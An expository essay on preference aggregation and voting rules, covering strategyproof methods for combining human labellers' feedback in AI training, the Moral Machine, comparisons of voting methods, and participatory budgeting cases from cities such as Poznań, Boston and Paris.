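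A single labeller can also destroy almost all of the value by lying. Suppose nine labellers each care mildly about accuracy, and one answer is very accurate. The tenth slightly prefers another answer, which is full of bullet points. Nobody cares about bullet points, but she claims to love them. If her claimed preference is as strong as the other nine labellers' real preferences combined, her answer can win even though it is worth almost nothing to anyone. Scaling everyone's preferences to the same overall strength would prevent this, but labeller 1's lie about warmth would still work.

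Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with n labellers and no further assumptions, an exactly strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/n of the best total value, or 5% with twenty labellers, however many comparisons it uses. Suppose every labeller has a different favourite worth 1, and all share a second choice worth almost 1. The shared choice has a total value of nearly n, while each favourite has a total of about 1. By Gibbard's results, a strategyproof rule can only follow a single labeller, choose between two fixed options, or mix such rules at random. With enough possible answers, none of these can reliably find the shared choice.

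### Taking the median of the labellers' preferences

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and add assumptions. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, assumes that labellers value answers by a weighted sum of known features. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most likely. The method has four steps:

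1. Estimate each labeller's feature weights from that labeller's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights behind the labels. More comparisons make the region smaller.
3. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights. Repeating this for every combination of weights in the regions gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each way the system could behave by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the behaviour with the best result.

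The method also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. This is a strong assumption because, for example, more detail usually makes an answer longer. If it holds, the system raises a feature as far as possible when the median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible when the median is negative. In effect, the labellers decide by majority vote whether answers should have more or less of each feature, so nobody would gain by lying if the estimates were exact.

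In practice, the estimates contain errors, so a labeller may gain a little by lying. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of comparisons per labeller, so halving the gain takes four times as many comparisons. The possible gain also depends on how well the comparisons cover everything the system might do, since a lie could push the system in any direction.

With d features, n labellers and T comparisons per labeller, the bound on the lost value is proportional to √(d/n) + n√(d/T), ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. If the number of labellers doubles, each needs four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. This is only an upper bound, but it suggests the method scales poorly with the number of labellers.

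The first term is less secure. The proof treats the median as close to the mean in a large group, which is true only if preferences are spread fairly evenly around the mean. Suppose 60% of labellers give caution a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, however many labellers there are. The method would make the system as cautious as possible, although the least cautious system has the highest total value. This doesn't affect the protection against lying, but it means the method need not approach the best outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the method with proofs but not experiments, so it is hard to know how it would perform with real labellers.

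### Voting on one decision at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues study systems that make many separate choices between two options. If preferences are linear, the system can settle each choice by a vote based on people's stated preferences, using majority rule or any other rule under which extra support never hurts an option. Nobody gains by misreporting, because each choice has only two options and the benefits from different choices add up. Gibbard's theorem, which rules out everything except random dictatorships, doesn't apply because it assumes people may hold a much wider range of preferences than linear ones.

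Random dictatorship is strategyproof here too. Developers don't need to train a separate model for each person, because a single model that answers with the right probabilities can give each person the same average benefit as choosing among separate models at random, either exactly or as closely as the developers like. But the loss of total value has no upper limit. Suppose a policy would harm one person by 100 and benefit each of 99 others by 1. Rejecting it is slightly better overall, but random dictatorship accepts it 99% of the time, and a majority vote would always accept it.

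Pooled training becomes strategyproof in this setting if labels are noise-free, meaning labellers always pick the answer they prefer. Real labellers are less consistent, so they can gain influence by exaggerating. Someone with a slight preference for y might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but she would have more influence if she chose it every time. The result also depends on the system giving each answer with its predicted probability. If the developers train it to give only the highest-scoring answer, labellers again have the usual reasons to manipulate a Borda count.

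On real preferences in four areas, including kidney allocation and food donations, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible total value, because extreme cases like the one above didn't arise. But among 2,387 people who had judged language-model answers, it left some worse off than if the system had chosen at random, as did pooled training and maximising total value. Guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit prevents this but lowers the average benefit.

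### The Moral Machine

An early attempt to build such a system used answers from the Moral Machine, a public website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. A visitor might have to decide whether the car should kill three passengers or a pedestrian and his dog. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 per person. They estimated how much each person cared about features such as the victims' number and age, and combined these estimates into one summary model. When the car faces a dilemma, the system uses this model to predict how everyone would rank the available options, and then applies a voting rule.

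Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters at this last step. In the summary model, the option with the highest typical value wins or ties under every rule that is anonymous and neutral and in which gaining support never hurts an option, including plurality, Borda and Copeland. This makes the system fast, since it only has to find that option. These rules can disagree about real ballots, as they do for the nine voters, but they agree here because the summary has replaced the voters' varied preferences with a single pattern. The important decision is therefore how to make the summary.

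Noothigattu and colleagues made it by averaging people's preference vectors, the weights each person gives to the features. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this step with a simple model. The population has a majority and a minority, each with a single shared preference vector. Both vectors have the same length, and dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction. The share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree is then the angle between their vectors divided by 180°. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how often the minority gets its way in disputed cases if everyone is honest.

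| Minority's share of the population | Groups disagree on 1/3 of cases | On 1/2 | On 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 6% |
| 30% | 28% | 26% | 13% |
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. If the groups report strategically, the majority can always cancel the minority's influence by exaggerating in the opposite direction. So the majority wins every disputed case in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report. Sometimes no stable outcome exists. With a minority of 40%, this happens if the groups disagree on more than about 77% of cases.

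Feffer and colleagues point out that random dictatorship would give the minority exactly its share. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs has the same drawback because it also takes this median.

### Whether labellers have a reason to lie

Labellers are often paid workers who may never use the finished system, so they usually have little to gain by lying about which answer is better. Non-manipulability may therefore not matter much. For a paid project on everyday questions, careless labelling is probably a bigger problem than strategic labelling.

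The objection is much weaker when the people giving feedback are affected by the result. One of the datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues used comes from 412 Food Rescue, a programme that distributes donated food. Nineteen people with a stake in the programme each made 45 choices about who should receive the food. In such a small group, each person's answers noticeably affect the result, and the participants may well know what the others want.

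Open websites attract people with strong views as well as casual visitors. Anyone could take part in the Moral Machine, including people with an interest in how self-driving cars behave. Wojtowicz and colleagues screened its data for bots before using it. A company that trains a system on its users' ratings has a similar problem, because users care about the answers they will get and can often open more than one account.

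## Choosing a method for a decision aid

Every method has drawbacks, so the designer of a decision aid has to work out which ones matter least in the case at hand. The table compares eight methods. Under approval voting, voters tick every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most ticks wins.

| Method | Anonymous | Strategyproof | Safe from false names | Computing cost | Effort per voter | Main sacrifice |
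|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | yes | only with two options | no | one pass through the ballots | name a favourite | all views about other options |
| Approval | yes | only if voters see options as simply good or bad | no | one pass | a yes or no for each option | differences among the ticked options |
| Borda | yes | only with two options | no | one pass | rank every option | protection against burying a strong rival |
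| Kemeny | yes | only with two options | no | seconds for 20 options, NP-hard as m grows | rank every option | fast counting of long lists |
| Median | yes | yes, if preferences are single-peaked | no | sorting the figures | name one figure | use on questions without a natural line |
| Random dictatorship | yes | yes | no | one draw | name a favourite | predictability |
| VCG | yes | yes, if the rule finds the exact best option | no | easy for short lists, NP-hard for many combinations | put a money value on every option | equal influence for rich and poor |
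| Random sample of voters | only before the draw | depends on the rule for the sampled ballots | only with a checked register | less than a full count | none for most people | a vote for everyone |

Anonymity rarely helps in choosing between these methods, because nearly all of them have it. All seven methods that count everybody's ballots are vulnerable to false names. Under VCG, for instance, the two residents who each claimed 65 and paid nothing could be one person with two accounts. Rules that resist extra accounts, such as buying every book that at least one member wants, don't depend on how many people want each option.

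### Questions to ask, in order

An early answer can settle the matter or make later questions pointless, so the order is important.

1. Are the voters people with a stake in the result? If they are criteria or algorithms, the designer will usually want to give them unequal weights.
2. Does anyone check identities? If not, a count of ballots can't safely decide anything that people care enough about to cheat.
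3. How many voters and options are there? Most people can rank five options but not sixty. In a small group, one ballot is more likely to change the result, so lying pays more often.
4. Are voters' preferences single-peaked along a line known in advance? If so, the median removes the incentive to lie, and the designer can usually stop here.
5. Would people accept chance or payments? Chance suits small, frequent decisions, and payments suit firms sharing a cost better than neighbours choosing a park. If people reject both, some voters will sometimes gain by lying, and the designer can only make this rarer or less harmful.
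6. Is the result binding? An advisory vote can report ties and full tallies and leave close calls to whoever decides. But people may still exaggerate to influence that person.

### When the voters are criteria

A transport department might compare bids for new buses by price, noise and comfort. Each criterion ranks the bids, much as a voter would. In *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny point out that this problem and voting are formally so close that one can often move between them by replacing "voter" with "criterion". But they warn against applying voting axioms to criteria without thought. Anonymity, for example, is irrelevant when some criteria matter more than others.

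The risk of manipulation comes from whoever sets the scores and weights, since a criterion has no interests and can't lie. Suppose price counts for 60% and noise for 40%, and each criterion gives the worst bid 0 and the best bid 1. Bid A costs €100,000 per bus and makes 70 decibels of noise, while bid B costs €120,000 and makes 60. A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now someone adds bid C, which costs €200,000 and is as loud as A. Nobody would choose C, but it extends the price scale, which raises B's price score from 0 to 0.8. B then wins by 0.88 to 0.6.

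The department can prevent this by fixing the ends of the price scale before any bids arrive. Bouyssou and colleagues think that conditions about adding and removing options matter more in decision aid than in voting, because the list of options often changes during the work. The list of criteria can grow too. If all criteria have equal weight, splitting noise into "inside the bus" and "outside the bus" counts noise twice, just as voting again under a second name counts a voter twice.

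The department has an advantage over an electorate because it may already have some overall preferences. If its director is sure that X and Y are both better than Z but hesitates between X and Y, an analyst can choose weights that rank both above Z and use the method only to compare X with Y. Because the weights must reproduce judgements the director has already made, it is also harder to pick weights that favour a particular bid.

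Combining the outputs of several algorithms raises a similar problem. Three programs trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, so giving each a full vote can count one error three times.

### Seven committee members ranking five applicants

A hiring committee of seven choosing among five applicants should probably use the Kemeny rule on sealed rankings. Ranking five applicants takes little effort, no head-to-head vote can tie if all seven members rank everyone, and a computer has only 120 possible orders to check.

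The rule also works well when the first choice turns the job down, because the other four applicants are still in a Kemeny order. A better order for them would have improved the full ranking too. The same is true if the last applicant withdraws. The Borda rule doesn't guarantee this. After Carla's lie, for example, the ballots were bacd twice and acdb once, and a won. Bouyssou and colleagues use the same ballots to show that if c and d withdraw, b beats a by two votes to one.

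The most serious objection is that a single member can manipulate the result. Suppose three members rank the applicants abcde, one ranks them cdeab, two rank them bcdea, and the seventh, Eva, ranks them bacde. On honest ballots, a beats every rival by 4 to 3 and comes first. If Eva moves a from second place to last, then c, d and e each beat a by 4 to 3. The Kemeny ranking becomes bcdea, and Eva's favourite, b, gets the job.

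The damage here is modest, since the Borda rule would also have chosen b from the honest ballots. The committee can also discourage such lies by collecting all the rankings at once and then showing each member's ranking to everyone. Eva would have to explain why she put a strong applicant last. But junior members may then hesitate to disagree with senior ones, so a committee with a domineering chair should keep the ballots secret.

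Some committees prefer to score applicants, because a ranking doesn't show whether the first is much better than the second. Vetschera, Sarabando and Dias (2014), in *Levels of incomplete information in group decision models*, simulated an intermediate format, in which members rank the options and then order the gaps between neighbouring options by size. With five applicants, members would order four gaps. This is easier than giving exact scores, and the results were close in several respects. But the simulated members answered honestly. Vetschera and colleagues note that exact scores give more weight to people who report large differences. Real members could exploit this by exaggerating, and if that seems likely, plain rankings are safer.

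### Residents setting one budget figure

If a town wants residents to decide how much to spend on parks, it should ask each resident for one figure and take the median. Nobody gains by exaggerating, and the question takes a minute to answer. With an even number of voters, the town should announce in advance whether the lower or higher of the two middle figures counts. Averaging them would give the people who named those figures a reason to exaggerate.

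A large city can ask a random sample of residents instead of everyone. If everyone in a sample of about 6,600 replies, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99% confidence that the median of their figures lies between the 48th and 52nd percentiles of the whole city's figures. The sampled residents still have no reason to lie.

The main difficulty is that a resident's answer depends on where the money comes from. She might want €5 million for parks if the town takes it from road building, but only €2 million if it comes from schools. If the question doesn't name the source, she has to guess. The town should therefore say what it would cut to pay for the parks. If residents are also deciding what to cut, the question has two dimensions, and taking the median of each separately can produce a combination that everyone likes less than some alternative.

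The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 51% of residents want to spend nothing and 49% want €10 million, the parks get nothing. A town that finds this unacceptable would have to defend a different rule before seeing the figures.

### 100,000 people choosing among 60 projects

Votes of this size occur in participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. The simplest rule, which theorists call greedy, funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. It can leave a large minority with nothing.

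Suppose ten residents have €100,000 to spend. Six live in the north and want two projects there, which cost €50,000 each. Four live in the south and want one project, which costs €40,000. The greedy rule funds both northern projects. The Method of Equal Shares, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced in 2021, instead gives each resident control of €10,000. A project goes ahead only if its supporters can pay for it together, and the rule starts with the one that costs each supporter least. The northerners pay about €8,330 each for their first project and can't afford the second. The southerners pay €10,000 each for theirs. (The last €10,000 stays unspent, so the city also needs a rule for leftovers.)

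According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), cities in the Netherlands, Poland and Switzerland used the method between 2023 and 2025. In Aarau, Switzerland, it selected at least one project from every district, whereas the greedy rule would have selected only city-wide and central-district projects. Small groups can also use the method. In *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), 38 Swiss residents evaluated 121 cultural proposals and used a version of it to divide CHF 378,901 among 43 of the proposals. Each resident had an equal virtual budget, and groups that assessed particular kinds of impact had their own weighted budgets.

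A city asking 100,000 people to choose among 60 projects should check voters against a register, let them tick the projects they like, and select the winners with the method of equal shares. The computation is easy, but reading 60 descriptions at a minute each would take an hour, so most people will look at only some of them. Showing each voter the projects in a random order stops the first few from getting most of the attention.

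Supporters of the second northern project will complain that it had six votes and lost to a project with four. The city can answer that the northerners had already spent most of their share, but it has to explain how the shares work before the vote if it wants the losers to accept this answer.

Equal shares can also reward lying. Suppose ten residents have €10,000 each and all want a €50,000 clinic, while Ana and Ben also want a €14,000 bus shelter. If everyone is honest, each pays €5,000 for the clinic, which leaves Ana and Ben with €10,000 between them, too little for the shelter. If Ana doesn't tick the clinic, the other nine pay for it, and she and Ben have about €14,440 left, so she gets both projects. One person could rarely do this among 100,000 voters, but an organised neighbourhood might.

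### Experience from four cities

The Polish city of Poznań held a vote of almost this size in October 2025. Miasto Poznań's *Wyciąg z raportu ewaluacji Poznańskiego Budżetu Obywatelskiego 2026* (2026) reports 76,472 valid ballots on 171 projects. Voters had up to five votes, one per project category, and confirmed their ballots with a code sent to a mobile phone.

Poznań protected its districts by dividing much of the money among them in advance, using a formula based 60% on population and 40% on area. This is simpler to explain than equal shares but cruder. A playground and sports project in one district won 440,000 złoty with 223 votes (nearly 2,000 złoty per vote), while a school's outdoor area in another won 800,000 złoty with 5,644 votes (about 140 per vote).

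Two of the city-wide winners each combined activities in many neighbourhoods into one project. A greening project covering 14 neighbourhoods received 19,541 votes, while the other winner in its category received 6,099. A series of cultural events in 20 neighbourhoods received 18,505 votes, while the next project received 7,348. These projects may have been popular for other reasons, but combining local benefits is an effective way to collect votes when each person can choose only one project in a category, and strategyproofness does not prevent it.

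A code sent by text message limits each phone number, rather than each person, to one ballot. Stricter checks can exclude people. UODO, the Polish data protection authority, notes that cities often ask voters for a national identification number, which some foreign residents don't have. Miasto Koszalin describes a compromise in another Polish city, which let people vote if they were on the residents' register or held a local resident's card. For city-wide investments, voters gave 3, 2 and 1 points to their three favourite projects. With this shortened Borda ballot, they didn't have to rank the whole list.

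Boston's vote in early 2026 was much smaller. The Boston Office of Participatory Budgeting's *Ideas in Action Final Report FY26* (2026) says that 4,919 residents voted on 13 proposals, and that the city funded the top eight from a budget of $2.2 million. Voters could choose up to five proposals and chose 4.5 on average, according to the office's *Ideas in Action Cycle 2 Evaluation 2025-26 Voting Report* (2026). The city takes this as a sign that people engaged with the whole list and weren't just responding to campaigns for single projects. That is plausible, and the average also suggests that five choices were not too much work. The report also infers that most voters will see some of their choices funded, but this is less impressive because only five proposals lost, so a voter with five choices would have had to pick exactly those five to miss every winner.

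Campaigning affected turnout. One post by an advocacy group had over 130,000 views and brought in about 400 extra votes, roughly 8% of the 4,919 total. Nothing suggests that these votes were improper. Still, the square root of the total is only about 70, so a group of 400 voting together could easily decide a close contest. Turnout was also uneven, from 18.3 votes per thousand residents in Jamaica Plain to 2.7 in South Boston. An anonymous rule can't correct for this, because it gives equal weight only to the people who vote.

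Paris received 162,395 votes on 261 projects in 2025, and 104 of the projects won, according to *Les lauréats 2025* (Ville de Paris, 2025). The city explained its voting rule in *Le Jugement majoritaire, qu’est-ce que c’est ?* (Ville de Paris, 2021). Voters give each project one of four grades, from "I love it" to "I'm not convinced". The city then ranks the projects by median grade and uses the share of higher grades to break ties.

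Letting people support several projects does not eliminate tactical voting, although the guide says it does. With 19 projects, the number on the 2025 city-wide ballot, at least five must share a median grade, so the ranking depends heavily on the tie-break. If the shared grade is "I like it", voters who only like a project can help it by claiming to love it.

The 2025 ballot also shows why a voting rule should take costs into account. Ville de Paris' *Budget participatif* (2025) lists 19 city-wide projects that would have cost almost €38 million together, for a budget of €6 million. The two winners cost €5 million. A rule based only on popularity gives a €180,000 project no advantage for its low cost. With knapsack ballots, each voter instead chooses a set of projects that fits the budget, which requires extra arithmetic. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* describes data from 32 elections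 on a Stanford platform, in which voters often chose cheaper projects with knapsack ballots than with ballots that only limited the number of choices.

### An open web consultation without identity checks

If a ministry invites anyone on the internet to propose and support ideas for a new law, it shouldn't let the number of votes decide anything. It can publish every idea that at least one person supports, since nobody gains by opening extra accounts under that rule, and then ask a random sample of people from a checked register to judge the list.

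Organisers often want to make voting easier. Région Île-de-France's *Je vote pour un projet* (2024) announces that people can now vote in the region's environmental budget without an account, for as many projects as they like but only once for each. How well the site can enforce that limit depends on how reliably it can distinguish one visitor from another.

If the ministry wants ratings from the website too, it can borrow an idea from *A group decision making support system for the Web* (Morente-Molinera, Kou and colleagues, 2018). Each participant judges a random subset of the options, and the system shows options with few judgements more often. If each person judges ten of 60 ideas, a cheat promoting one idea would see it on only about one account in six. Honest participants also have less to read. The system can save storage by adding each ballot to running totals and then deleting it,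 but then participants can't change their ratings and the ministry can't remove ballots that later turn out to be false. The ministry should therefore keep the ballots.

The best argument against this plan is that it moves power from cheats to the ministry, which could ignore a popular idea by citing the risk of fraud. People may also see little reason to take part if their votes don't count. The ministry can partly answer these objections by promising in advance to send every idea to the sample, publish the sample's judgements and explain in writing why it rejects any idea that most of the sample supports.

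### Understanding and trust

A designer could reasonably put people's understanding and trust ahead of anonymity, non-manipulability and scalability. If a group refuses to accept the result, the rule's other virtues are of little use. Strategyproofness also depends partly on understanding, because someone who doesn't see how a median works may exaggerate anyway. Heitzig and Simmons consider it a drawback of their own Nash Lottery that people can't easily follow how it turns ballots into probabilities.

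Voters may also prefer different methods from the ones designers expect. The Living Library summarises experiments in which people voted on a fictional city budget. They preferred ranking projects or distributing points to ticking projects, even though it took more effort, and they found the method of equal shares fairer than the greedy rule. No real money was at stake, so people may not be willing to make the same effort on a ballot with 60 projects.

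But trust can also keep a bad rule in use. Plurality is familiar and easy to explain, yet it can elect the option that most voters rank last. A group may also stop trusting an easily manipulated rule as soon as someone openly exploits it. It seems better to treat understanding as a minimum standard. The designer can discard any method that the organiser can't explain with a short example, then compare the rest on the three requirements. A practice vote on something harmless, such as where to hold the next meeting, will quickly show whether people can follow the count.
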